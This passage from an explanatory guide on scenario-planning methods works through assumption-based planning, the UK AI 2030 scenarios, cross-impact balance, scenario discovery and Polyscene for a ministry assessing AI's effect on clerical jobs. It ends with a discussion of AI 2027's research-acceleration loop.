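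For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the planners define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Signposts here show that the assumption is weakening. A shaping action tries to keep the assumption true, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. In a 2002 book, Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the difference with an unreliable car that somebody needs for a dinner date. Taking it to the garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's car is a hedge. Planners find hedges by writing a scenario in which the assumption has already failed and asking what they would wish they had done. (Scenario scrutiny, which is a way of testing policies, involves looking for a plausible scenario in which a proposal works.)

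The evidence for this method also comes from the people who developed it. Dewar recalls a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 appeared to assume that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was surprised when RAND's team pointed this out, but agreed to consider a downturn. The market turned before the company had got far, and Dewar judged that the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that even following one plan for years would prove little without a rival plan to compare it with. They therefore ask only whether planners find the method useful, although planners can like a method that doesn't improve their plans.

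The two methods differ most in how they shorten the list of assumptions. Fazer's planners asked management which ones to focus on. RAND's team preferred to keep nearly all of them until it had checked which were vulnerable, and wanted leaders involved in any earlier cut. The ministry could reasonably combine the methods by using RAND's two tests to choose the three or four assumptions, then writing scenarios in which they fail. Otherwise the choice depends too much on what senior officials already find interesting.

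### Two assumptions in the British scenarios

Scenario writers also make assumptions, for instance when they remove combinations of drivers. The Government Office for Science lists several of its own in a section on limitations, including that adoption generally follows capability and that the UK government does not intervene. The first assumption visibly affects the scores the office gives its five scenarios on scales from 1 to 5.

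| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In every scenario where capability reaches 3, adoption is at least 4, so the set includes no future in which AI is very capable but employers use it little.

In such a future, software could settle almost any insurance claim by 2030, but a person would still sign off every case because insurers would be liable for the software's mistakes and customers would distrust it. The ministry's employment figures might look much as they do in Slow Burn, where the software can't do the whole job. But because the software in the missing future can, a single court ruling could let insurers automate in one year what they had put off for five. A ministry that saw steady employment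 and concluded it was in Slow Burn would be unprepared for that ruling.

Leaving out UK policy makes the scenarios easier to use for testing, but it also removes every future in which Parliament requires a human signature on claims, or the Treasury makes it cheaper to employ people. These decisions are outside a single department's control. A labour ministry has about as much control over the finance ministry as over software companies, so it should add other departments' likely policies back in before using the scenarios.

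The two choices also reinforce each other. The Government Office for Science says public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust leads the government to intervene. Leaving intervention out of scope therefore also excludes one of the more likely routes to AI that is capable but little used.

Departments that adapt the scenarios can add their own assumptions. The Department of Health and Social Care chose to assume high AI capability and focus on how the health system would use advanced AI, so it worked with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That may be sensible for a department worried about falling behind, but it means nobody tested its strategy against a future in which AI progress slows and the promised savings don't arrive.

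The office deserves credit for publishing all this, because it made the gaps easier for outsiders to find. But disclosing a gap does not fill it, and readers who go straight to the five stories will miss the disclosure.

### Who should be asked

People in the same organisation tend to share assumptions, so asking more of them adds little. Dewar suggests giving outsiders the planners' list with a note saying that the planners could think of no other load-bearing assumptions. The outsiders tend to add something that seems obvious to them, and Dewar says that this reveals some of the most critical hidden assumptions. Unum, for example, invited an executive who had recently held a leadership role at a close competitor.

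In a larger test of what different people notice, *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) collected 156 short stories from residents of EU countries about how generative AI could harm the news environment. The stories were set five years ahead, and 52 each came from news consumers, technology developers and content creators such as journalists and copywriters. The researchers analysed 119 of them, after removing those that were off topic or showed signs of haste or AI authorship.

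All three groups wrote about lost jobs, misinformation and social division. Beyond that, people tended to notice what was close to them. Harm to well-being, such as addiction and depression, came up mostly in the consumers' stories. Developers were the ones who wrote about security, and content creators described the decline of journalism in the most detail. The researchers also asked whether requiring AI-generated content to be labelled would help. Among content creators, 29% (11 people) thought it would have no effect, compared with 18% of developers (seven) and 15% of consumers (five). These numbers are small, but it makes sense to ask people who know a trade how others in it would get round a rule.

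Nobody in any group mentioned the environmental harms of AI, which experts regularly list. Kieslich and colleagues attribute this partly to their instructions, which directed people towards the news. Their participants were also mostly white and well educated, with an average age in the thirties. A wider group can therefore share a blind spot too, and the researchers see their method as an addition to expert assessment, not a replacement. Because they asked only about harms, the study can't show which benefits people would have overlooked.

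The Government Office for Science relied on experts. The outside contributors it thanks are mostly from technology companies, universities and policy institutes, and none are from a trade union. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits and job centres, is not listed among the departments that took part in the workshops. These absences suggest where to look for missing assumptions in the labour scenarios, though they don't make the scenarios wrong.

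The ministry could ask people involved in office work to each write a 300-word story about how their own part of it changes by 2032. The writers could include a payroll clerk, a claims manager who decides how many people to hire, an insurer's lawyer, a recruitment agency and some 22-year-olds looking for office work. It would be better to collect the stories before showing anyone the officials' list, because people who have read a list tend to comment on its contents. Officials shouldn't treat the stories as a poll and count how many predict job losses, because a single story is enough to justify adding something the list is missing.

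### Three assumptions, reversed

Suppose these conversations and a close reading of the budget paper leave the ministry with three assumptions that its plans depend on and that could fail before 2032.

**"Displaced staff find other office work."** The retraining budget depends on this assumption, because most of the courses prepare people for other office jobs. To reverse it, officials need a reason why those jobs disappear too. Suppose a claims handler loses her job in 2028 and spends two years training in payroll, only to find that payroll software has improved just as fast, since both jobs consist of checking documents against rules. She ends up working in a care home for lower pay, where wage insurance helps her but the training doesn't. In a harsher British scenario, Transformation Economy, only half of the people AI replaces find new jobs at all, and wage insurance does nothing for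 the rest.

A useful signpost would be the jobs former clerks hold a year after leaving, which the ministry may be able to get from tax records. As a hedge, it could sign contracts with colleges that let it move student places from office courses to nursing or electrical courses at short notice.

**"Firms adopt slowly."** This assumption makes it seem safe to wait for better evidence. Officials have watched insurers take years to replace a single database, and they expect AI adoption to be just as slow. But insurers might not need to rebuild anything. In a scenario that reverses this assumption, a new company offers to process claims with software at a third of the usual cost. One insurer signs, its rivals can't match its prices, and within 18 months a dozen contracts have moved most of the country's claims handling to software, even though each firm still changes its own systems as slowly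 as before. The Government Office for Science describes a similar pressure in Transformation Economy, where competition from companies built around AI encourages others to accept the legal risks.

The ministry could track the share of claims that outside processors handle. It could try to shape events by asking for a law requiring notice before large transfers of work. As a hedge, it could build the payment system for wage insurance early and leave it switched off.

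The officials expect slow adoption whatever AI can do, while the British Government Office for Science assumes in its scenarios that adoption will follow capability. Borrowing the British scenarios would therefore challenge the ministry's view, but it would leave out the case in which AI becomes very capable and adoption stays slow.

**"Job losses show up first as dismissals."** The ministry relies on this assumption when it watches redundancy notices for warning of job losses. The recruitment agency would probably be the first to object. Employers who are unsure about new software can avoid the cost and bad publicity of dismissals by not replacing people who leave. In Slow Burn, some of the effect on jobs comes through reduced hiring, and in Transformation Economy, entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors while demand for experienced experts holds up. Redundancy notices could stay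 flat for three years while the number of clerks falls steadily.

If this assumption fails, waiting becomes much riskier, because officials would take the lack of dismissals as proof that firms were adopting slowly. They need to watch hiring too, starting with advertisements for junior posts. Different people would also need help. A 23-year-old who has never had an office job has no previous wage to insure and no old occupation to retrain from. A subsidy for employers who take on trainees might help her, but it isn't among the ministry's three options.

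## How are many uncertainties turned into a few scenarios?

The ministry has three assumptions that could each hold or fail by 2032, which makes eight possible futures. Every further yes-or-no question doubles the number, so six questions give 64 futures and nine give 512. That is too many for officials to write up or for a minister to read, so officials have to choose a handful without discarding the one that would have changed their plan.

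### Two axes and four corners

Workshops often use a shortcut called the two-by-two matrix (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, *Polyscene*, 2026). Participants pick the two drivers they find most uncertain, choose two extreme outcomes for each, and draw the drivers as crossed axes. They then write a scenario for each of the four corners.

The ministry might choose the pace of AI progress (slow or fast) and adoption by employers (limited or broad) as the axes of its matrix. If progress is fast and adoption is broad, most clerks might move into new occupations, or they might find no work at all. Whether retraining is worth paying for depends largely on which of these happens, but neither axis covers it, so the writer settles it while drafting, often without noticing.

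The two axes may also move together. Officials who think better software always gets used more will find "fast and broad" and "slow and limited" natural, and won't take the other two corners seriously. That leaves them with a single scale from little change to a lot of change, much like the default three.

The matrix is still useful because it fits on one slide, a group can fill it in during an afternoon, and the four stories are bound to differ in some way. Wack's unsuccessful first attempt at Shell's French company used this format, though the choice of axes was probably as much to blame as the format. But a team that uses only two axes has to be right about both.

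### Thirty-two combinations, five scenarios

Morphological analysis can handle more drivers. Analysts list the possible states of each driver, combine them in every way, and remove the combinations whose states could not occur together.

The Government Office for Science combined this method with workshops for its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation. Each became an axis between two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations it judged implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

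That vote mattered a great deal, because 13 candidates allow 1,287 different sets of five. Experts who vote for one scenario at a time can each choose sensibly and still produce a lopsided set, because diversity is a property of the whole set. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) never scores cooperation between countries above 3 out of 5. This may be partly because the office deliberately left out largely favourable futures. A department whose plan depended on an international agreement could not have used the set to see what a world with such an agreement would look like.

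The 2026 update has six uncertainties because the office separated the effect of AI on jobs from the extent of its use. Two extremes on six axes would give 64 combinations. The office says it used the same methodology as before, but the only screening described in its method chapter is the one from 2023. The chapter gives no new count of combinations considered or kept, and mentions no second vote. The office does describe new evidence for each uncertainty, revised axes with scores from 1 to 5, and workshops that tested the drafts. Many of the old themes return, and only Augmented Growth has entirely new ones. The office therefore seems to have developed the new scenarios from the old five rather than screening combinations again.

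In the first set, a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. The updated set has no scenario with this combination of high capability and low use. Somebody may have considered the combination and rejected it, or it may have disappeared when the office rewrote the stories. Without a published second screening, readers can't tell which.

### Why 512 became ten

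Between August 2024 and April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations identified 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI, and kept nine that it judged reasonably independent of one another. It set aside the rest as either too early in the chain of causes, such as a global recession, or too late in it.

The Centre set aside job losses and rapid uptake of AI, among other parameters, as too far down the causal chain. It reasoned that job losses depend largely on how autonomous AI systems are, and that uptake depends on their capabilities and on competition between developers. The right choice of drivers depends on the decision the user is making. Leaving these two out is defensible for a think tank concerned with who controls advanced AI, but it would be a serious mistake for the ministry, which needs to vary both.

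The Centre turned each of its nine parameters into a yes-or-no question. "Powerful open-weight models", for example, means that anybody can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. "Guardrails against misuse" means that safeguards are good enough to prevent misuse that kills more than a million people, causes more than $100 billion in damage or shifts an election result by more than 3%. Such definitions are useful because two people can check whether they are describing the same future, but they also hide differences of degree. A cyberattack that caused $90 billion in damage, for instance, would not by itself count as a failure of the guardrails.

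Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations of answers. The Centre looked for pairs and triplets of answers that it could exclude. This is much faster than examining the combinations one at a time, because excluding a single pair removes a quarter of them, or 128.

The Centre describes four exclusions, and they rest on quite different grounds:

- It removed futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, unless there is a multilateral agreement. If the front-runner is an American company, this is simple logic. If it is Chinese, both statements can be true, so the exclusion also assumes that no Chinese company will pull a year ahead.
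- It removed any escalating race between the American and Chinese governments in which AI has not automated AI research, because it thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as urgent enough. That is a claim about how governments behave, and a specialist in Chinese policy could dispute it.
- It removed futures with neither automated AI research nor a reliable way to align very capable systems with their developers' goals. Its reason was that alignment matters less if the systems stay weaker.
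- It removed futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse.

The Centre thought the last of these was plausible. It dropped the combination because futures with misuse seemed more relevant to policymakers and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. (The code it published for this exclusion names the opposite pair, open models with failed guardrails, so anybody who rebuilt the set from the code would delete the wrong futures.)

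The ministry would want its set to include a future in which nobody abuses open models on a large scale, because such models are one way for small payroll firms to get good software cheaply. A minister who saw every powerful open model end in disaster might also conclude that open models always do. One published ending, A Bright Winter, partly fills the gap. Open models spread widely in it without catastrophe, but most of them are older or smaller.

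Together, the four exclusions leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The Centre then grouped these into about ten storylines, so most of the reduction came after the systematic part. Its team asked whether changing one more answer would alter what a policymaker had to do, and merged the versions where it would not. That is a good question, but answering it takes judgement, and another team would have drawn the groups differently.

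Twenty outside experts then reviewed the drafts. The team had assumed, for example, that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the two countries might settle into a long rivalry without open war, and the Centre wrote both endings. The review thus added an important alternative after the team had already worked out the combinations.

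| | Government Office for Science, 2023 | Centre for Future Generations, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 5 | 25, cut to 9 |
| States of each driver | 2 extremes | yes or no |
| Combinations | 32 | 512 |
| Left after exclusions | 13 | 210, if the four described are applied |
| Final choice | expert vote | grouping by the team, then expert review |
| Published | 5 scenarios | 5 scenarios with two endings each |

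In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) also place the five finished scenarios on a chart with two axes: how fast AI progresses and how few developers control the most advanced systems. They warn that they have not defined either dimension precisely. A two-by-two is better for displaying finished scenarios than for generating them, because readers can see how the scenarios relate while the stories keep details that the chart leaves out, such as whether the safeguards on an open model hold.

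The ministry should therefore record whether it removed each combination for being self-contradictory, implausible or not useful. Somebody may want to restore combinations removed for the last two reasons when the evidence or the decision changes.

### Adding up the pressures

Checking outcomes in pairs can miss a conflict that appears only when several are combined. For example, broad adoption of AI might be possible despite opposition from unions, insurers' lawyers or customers alone, but not from all three at once.

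Cross-impact balance tests for this. Analysts had been scoring the influence of one development on another since 1968, but critics objected that their elaborate calculations relied on rough expert judgements. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed a simpler version in 2001 and published it in 2006. Experts rate how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3, and analysts add up the scores.

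Suppose the ministry wants to test a future with accelerated AI progress, broad adoption and little new work for people. Officials start with adoption. Accelerated progress makes broad adoption more attractive, so they score its effect as +2 for broad adoption and −2 for limited adoption. Scarce new work makes broad adoption less likely, because dismissed clerks who can't find other jobs will campaign against the software. Officials think this effect is weak, so they score it as −1 for broad adoption and +1 for limited adoption.

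| Influence on adoption | Broad | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated progress | +2 | −2 |
| Little new work | −1 | +1 |
| **Total** | **+1** | **−1** |

Broad adoption scores +1 and limited adoption scores −1, so this part of the scenario is consistent. Suppose the union representative expects mass protests and a law against unsupervised software, so she scores scarce new work −3 for broad adoption and +3 for limited. The totals become −1 and +1, and the scenario fails. Scores of −2 and +2 would have produced a tie, which counts as a pass. Whether the ministry's most dramatic scenario is consistent therefore depends on how angry people would be, and the officials now know that this is what they disagree about.

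A scenario has to pass the same test for every driver. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, writes the rule as an inequality:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zⱼ is the state that the scenario assumes for driver j, l is any other state of that driver, and Cᵢⱼ is the score for the influence of driver i on driver j. The formula means that no other state of a driver may get more support from the other drivers than the one the scenario assumes. He recommends that the scores for one state's influence on all the states of another driver add up to zero, as the ministry's do, because whatever promotes one outcome inhibits the others.

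His own example has five people with opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which allows 243 combinations. Once he has scored who listens to whom, only two combinations are consistent with the scores. Either everybody is indifferent, or Nancy and Max agree and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both. Neither listens to the other, but their views are connected through others, which few people would notice from reading the scores.

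When a scenario fails, analysts can switch each failing driver to the state with the most support and test again. If the union representative is right, this changes the ministry's scenario to one with accelerated progress, limited adoption and little new work. The British update lacks such a scenario, in which AI is capable but little used.

The method also works on far larger problems. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) used it in *Polycrisis Core Model* to study the world in 2040. They scored more than 1,800 influences among 11 drivers, including energy, inequality, conflict and the rollout of information technology. Of just over four million combinations, 11 passed. Nine were so alike that the team merged them into one future of poverty, violence and authoritarian rule. The other two were a general collapse and a great improvement in human welfare.

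The nine near-copies show that consistent scenarios need not be diverse. A team that took the first four from the list would have had a poor set. The results are also less robust than the drop from four million to 11 suggests. The three scenarios that the most failing combinations lead to all have a consistency value of zero, which means that at least one driver in each passed only by a tie. Changing a single score by one point could remove any of them. Homer-Dixon and his colleagues describe their results as the world's most probable futures, on the grounds that self-reinforcing states last. But the scores cannot show how quickly the world reaches such a state, or whether it will do so by 2040.

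The same problem affects the ministry. In 2032 the labour market may be halfway through a change, with software spreading quickly and a political reaction still growing. This future would fail the test because it cannot last indefinitely, but it could easily last three years, and the ministry would have to pay benefits throughout. When a scenario fails, officials should therefore ask what would change and how soon, rather than delete it for that reason alone. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes an extension that helps with this, in which researchers link scenarios from 2025 to 2050 and add shocks to see whether the consistent ones survive.

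The test can also show what experienced authors have missed. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied it to the four main storylines in the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios. That report came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's body for assessing climate science. They found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency. They also ranked a very large number of other combinations, which showed that the set underrepresented one type of future with highly carbon-intensive development.

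So a well-resourced group of experts, working mainly by discussion and judgement, had kept some combinations that were not very consistent internally and underrepresented others that were. Like the ministry's finding, this one depends on the scores. Other experts might have scored the influences differently, but they could then have argued about specific scores.

### The ministry's twelve combinations

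To build its own set of scenarios, the ministry chooses three drivers, two of which come from the assumptions it reversed, and defines the possible states of each in 2032.

AI progress may have slowed, continued at roughly its recent pace, or accelerated. Adoption is limited if a person still signs off most office cases, and broad if software closes most of them alone. There is much new work if most displaced office workers could find another job at similar pay, and little if they could not. With three states for progress and two each for adoption and new work, there are 12 combinations.

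Officials exclude the two combinations that pair accelerated progress with much new work, which leaves ten. They argue that if AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, it will also do most of the new office tasks, and that clerks could not retrain for skilled manual or care work in large enough numbers by 2032.

The argument is fairly strong where adoption is broad but weaker where it is limited, because AI can't take new jobs in workplaces that don't use it. The officials accept this and record the second exclusion as implausible rather than self-contradictory. If accelerating AI and plentiful office vacancies ever appear together, they will know which combination to restore.

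They then look for scenarios that differ from one another in at least two drivers, so that no scenario is merely a stronger version of its neighbour. They choose these four:

| Scenario | AI progress | Adoption | New work for people | In brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | slowed | limited | much | Software assists clerks, and those who leave find other jobs. |
| S2 | continued | limited | little | Software could do the work but people still sign, and employers have stopped hiring. |
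| S3 | continued | broad | much | Software closes most cases, and former clerks move into new occupations. |
| S4 | accelerated | broad | little | Software takes the old jobs and most of the new ones. |

This rule allows at most four scenarios, because adoption and new work can combine in only four ways. A fifth would repeat one of those combinations and differ from an existing scenario only in the pace of progress.

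Six different sets of four scenarios satisfy the rule, so the ministry still has to choose among them. One set drops S2 and S4 and adds a scenario of accelerated progress with limited adoption and one of slowed progress with broad adoption, both with little new work. That set would include the most extreme case of capable but unused AI, but no scenario in which AI progress accelerates and employers use AI everywhere. Some serious forecasters expect AI to be capable of all white-collar work within a year or two, so the ministry prefers to keep S4 and let S2 represent capable AI held back by law and habit.

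S1 is close to the ministry's ghost scenario, since firms adopt slowly and displaced staff find other work. Each of the other scenarios drops at least one of those assumptions, and S4 drops both. Without the first column, the four scenarios form a two-by-two matrix of adoption and new work. S2 and S3 justify including the third driver, because AI progresses at the same pace in both but the outcomes for a claims handler are very different.

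One drawback of this choice is that the table does not distinguish dismissals from a hiring freeze, which was the third assumption. The officials could add this distinction as a fourth driver, which would give 24 combinations before exclusions. Instead, they settle it inside each story, with a hiring freeze in S2 and rapid dismissals in S4, and say so in the annex. Critics fault the two-by-two matrix for the same sort of shortcut. Any finite number of drivers leaves some question to be settled inside the stories, and the officials can only choose which one.

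### Starting from the policy's failures

So far the officials have started from drivers and left the policy for later. Scenario discovery starts with the policy. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Bryant and Lempert, 2010) describes it as a way to find the conditions under which a particular policy fails.

Analysts run a simulation model of the policy thousands of times with different values for the uncertain inputs and mark the runs in which the policy misses its target. An algorithm then searches for a simple set of conditions, usually ranges of values for two or three inputs, that covers many of the failures and few of the successes. Those conditions become the core of a scenario.

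Suppose the ministry simulates wage insurance 10,000 times and it goes over budget in 1,000 of those runs. The algorithm finds that 720 of the failures occur when software closes more than half of all claims and new jobs pay at least a third less than the old ones. Another 180 runs meet both conditions but stay within budget. This pair of conditions has a coverage of 72%, the share of all failures it captures, and a density of 80%, the share of runs meeting it that fail. Analysts usually have to accept less of one measure to get more of the other. They also want few conditions, because a long list is hard to explain and plan around.

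A scenario found this way always matters to the decision, while one developed in a workshop may not. It also shows officials which uncertainties they can safely ignore, because its description leaves those out.

Scenario discovery is limited by the model it uses. The ministry has decades of data on what clerks do after a redundancy, but none on what they do when the next occupation is disappearing too. The algorithm can only search the inputs and ranges that people chose. If the model assumes that displaced workers always find a job within a year, no number of runs will produce a future in which they don't. Scenario discovery is probably better suited to estimating how large the insurance fund should be than to predicting what work will exist in 2032.

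### Polyscene

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balance produce combinations of end states, so someone still has to work out how the world could reach them. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues published in 2026, searches for whole sequences of events instead.

An analyst first writes a model of the subject that lists the actors, what each of them wants, and the events that can happen, with each event's conditions and effects. The analyst also picks a starting date, the drivers that distinguish one ending from another, and the maximum number of events in a story. A program then searches for every ending it can reach and returns one story for each.

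The program applies criteria much like the standards for a good scenario set, but as strict rules. Each action must serve the actor's aims, respond to someone else's action, or prepare for a step that does either. Certain facts may never be true together. By the end, something the organisation cares about must have changed, and the ending must differ from the one the organisation expects. Two stories with the same ending count as one. The program does not rank stories by likelihood, so it does not favour familiar futures.

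Abdelwahed and colleagues tried Polyscene on wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or not, which gives 32,768 possible endings. Limited to five events, Polyscene reached eight of these endings. Five pairs were at war in at least one of the eight. By 1 January 2026, three of those pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States) and two had not (Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States). None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in all eight endings had gone to war.

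That is a good score, but much of it is due to the starting data. Seven of the 15 pairs were already classed as hostile or tense, and all three wars were between pairs in that group. Polyscene narrowed those seven candidates to five. The researchers also knew who had fought when they chose the six countries, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

The stories are less convincing than the endings. In the one about Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support and threatens Russia before Russia attacks. A government that prepared for this sequence would have watched for the wrong signs.

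A second trial, on disruptions to four shipping routes, had similar strengths and weaknesses. In one story for the Suez Canal, container lines end up avoiding the route, as they did from December 2023. But the cause in the story was a blocked canal, while the real cause was attacks on ships. The program also missed the halts in production at several European car plants in January 2024, because it takes more than five events to reach a halt in this model. For the Panama Canal, it could not produce the shipping company Maersk's switch to rail during the drought of 2024, because the model contained no railway.

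A larger event budget helps with long chains, but not with missing railways. In the war trial, raising the number of events from four to seven increased the number of endings from five to 11. One of the new endings combined the war in Ukraine with a war between Iran and the United States, as happened in June 2025. Long chains matter to the ministry because an outside company could take over most of the country's claims only after at least five events, from the release of a good enough model to a regulator's consent. A program with a budget of four would miss that ending and show clerks' jobs as safe.

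A computer can repeat the search within seconds, so officials could rerun it whenever the facts changed, which they couldn't do with a workshop. They would still have to write down every event that could happen to an office worker before 2032. The Polyscene team had a ready-made catalogue of international events for the war model but had to assemble the shipping model from several sources. The ministry's task would be closer to the shipping model. The ministry might learn more from trying to list the events than from the program's output, since the list would show where officials have no idea what comes next.

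### How many scenarios can readers use?

These methods can produce far more scenarios than anyone can keep in mind. Workshops usually produce three to five, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues. The Centre for Future Generations expected its readers to handle about ten at most, and published them as five openings with two endings each. Stratfor preferred four scenarios, and Wack preferred three. These numbers come from practice, and none of the people who recommend them cites an experiment in which readers used sets of different sizes.

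One reason to prefer a small set of scenarios is that it takes less work to use. Readers who want to know how the scenarios differ have six pairs to compare if there are four scenarios, and 45 if there are ten. If the ministry judges each of its three options in every scenario, it has to make 12 judgements with four scenarios and 30 with ten, and officials who make 30 judgements in an afternoon are likely to make the last ones badly.

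The Centre's arrangement may make it possible to include more scenarios than the limit allows. Two endings that share an opening are easier to follow than two separate stories, and they draw attention to the event that separates them. The ministry could do this with S2 and S3, which have the same pace of AI progress. They could share an opening until, say, 2029, when a court decides whether an insurer may let software close claims on its own.

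The number of scenarios can also vary by reader. The minister needs four that she can tell apart without notes. Her analysts can keep all ten surviving combinations in an annex, along with the two they removed and the reasons. They should review the annex whenever a signpost changes, because the combination that best fits the new evidence may be one they left out of the minister's four.

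## How deep should the causal explanation go?

Each of the ministry's four scenarios is still only a row in a table. S4 combines accelerated AI progress with broad adoption and little new work, but it doesn't explain how the country gets there by 2032. An official might fill the gap with one sentence: "Claims software improves, so insurers get rid of their claims handlers." That sentence gives a cause but leaves out how long the change takes. The ministry would have time to wait for evidence if the jobs disappeared over ten years, but not if they disappeared over two.

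### Five questions for each link

Officials can test the causal depth of a story by splitting it into links and asking five questions about each one. What is the mechanism? What conditions does it need? How long does it take? Who acts, and why? What would an outsider observe if it were happening? The ministry's answers for two links, in which the delays are rough guesses, might look like this:

| | Insurers let software close claims without a human signature | Insurers employ fewer claims handlers |
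|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Checking every case costs more than the mistakes it catches. | Handlers have spare hours, and the insurer has no other work for them. |
| Conditions | The law allows it, and somebody will cover the cost of errors. | The number of claims does not rise enough to fill the hours. |
| Delay | one to three years of trials | months if many staff leave each year, longer if few do |
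| Who acts, and why | a claims director whose rivals have cut their prices | a finance director who saves money by not replacing leavers |
| What an outsider would observe | a rising share of claims closed without a signature | fewer advertisements for junior posts, then a smaller staff |

Asking who acts probably catches the most weak links. The subject of "AI displaces clerks" is a technology, so the sentence leaves out the claims director, who could have decided otherwise. The last question matters because officials can't use a link as a signpost if it leaves no evidence they can observe.

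Conditions are easy to forget because we take the present ones for granted. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) ask what would have happened if physicists had made the atomic bomb possible in the early 1930s, during the Depression and the rise of Hitler, instead of in 1945. They don't claim to know, but the same weapon would clearly have had a different history. They recommend writing one set of scenarios about AI and another about the society around it, then "injecting" the first into the second. The ministry could write one scenario in which the claims software from S4 is released during a hiring boom and another in which it is released during a recession.

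Some links form loops. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more of the same change, as when one insurer automates and cuts its prices, which forces its rivals to automate too. In a balancing loop, the change triggers a response that limits it, such as a law. A story also needs branching points, which are decisions that could plausibly go either way and are hard to undo, such as the court ruling that separates S2 from S3.

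### Two ways to lose 6% of office hours

A small formula shows how much the explanation can matter even when the outcome stays the same:

office hours displaced = share of tasks AI can do × share of firms using it × share of freed hours not refilled

The last term is there because a clerk whose software saves her an hour may spend the hour on something else. The ministry tries three sets of figures.

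| Future | Tasks AI can do | Firms using it | Hours freed | Freed hours not refilled | Hours displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong software, plenty of other work | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Weak software, little other work | 20% | 60% | 12% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong software, little other work | 60% | 80% | 48% | 60% | about 29% |

The first two futures look alike in the last column, but they call for different policies. With strong software and plenty of other work, firms free a fifth of all office hours and fill most of them with other tasks. Clerks mostly keep their jobs but need to learn those tasks, so short courses for people still in work make sense. With weak software and little other work, firms have no new tasks for clerks to learn, so the ministry would do better to help those who leave, through wage insurance or training for a different occupation.

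The two futures also differ in how much worse they could get. If every firm adopted the software and refilled none of the hours, strong software would displace 40% of office hours and weak software 20%.

The refilling term is the hardest to estimate. Prospect, a British magazine, recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once urged hospitals to stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since deployed more than 250 AI models, primarily in radiology, and it employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. So an organisation can automate heavily and still need more people. But the example doesn't show how many radiologists the clinic would have hired without AI, and demand for scans may grow while demand for payroll does not.

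The formula also counts hours rather than people, so a loss of 6% could mean that one clerk's job in 17 disappears or that everybody works slightly less. "Refilled" refers to other work in the same offices, whereas the "new work" driver in the ministry's scenarios is whether a displaced clerk can find a job anywhere at similar pay.

The formula's biggest simplification is to treat its three terms as independent. Suppose an insurer keeps its handlers and gives them time to call customers back. Once its rivals have automated and cut their prices, it may no longer be able to afford this, so the share of hours not refilled rises as more firms adopt. Officials might guess that this share rises by five percentage points for every ten points of adoption above 50%. If they start from the scenario with strong software and plenty of other work, and raise adoption to 80%, the original formula gives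 40% × 80% × 30%, or 9.6%. With the feedback, the last term becomes 45% and the result 14.4%.

A balancing loop could work against this. If displacement on that scale led parliament to require a human signature, adoption might fall back to 50%. But the handlers would have gone by then, and some would not return. The order of events matters because, in the scenario where outside processors take over most claims in 18 months, a law that takes three years to pass would come too late to save the jobs.

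### AI 2027 as a chain of causes

AI 2027 is a useful case because it tries to explain each step. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its coding agents let it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. Better algorithms produce a better agent, which speeds up the research again, and by January 2027 the company has an agent that triples the pace.

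A 50% speed-up means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it, including the time spent running experiments. The speed-up applies only to progress in algorithms. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to computing power.

They also describe a limit to the loop. Suppose the cost of training a given model normally halves every year. If AI made research a hundred times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but it might halve only five to ten times before researchers hit the same diminishing returns that people working without AI would have reached in five to ten years.

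AI 2027 explains the race between states through each side's motives. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best company is about six months behind. Its leaders think they can steal a model from OpenBrain, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. They can steal the current model or wait for a better one that they may not be able to steal. They wait and steal the better one in February 2027. A reader who finds this unlikely can point to the judgement they think is wrong.

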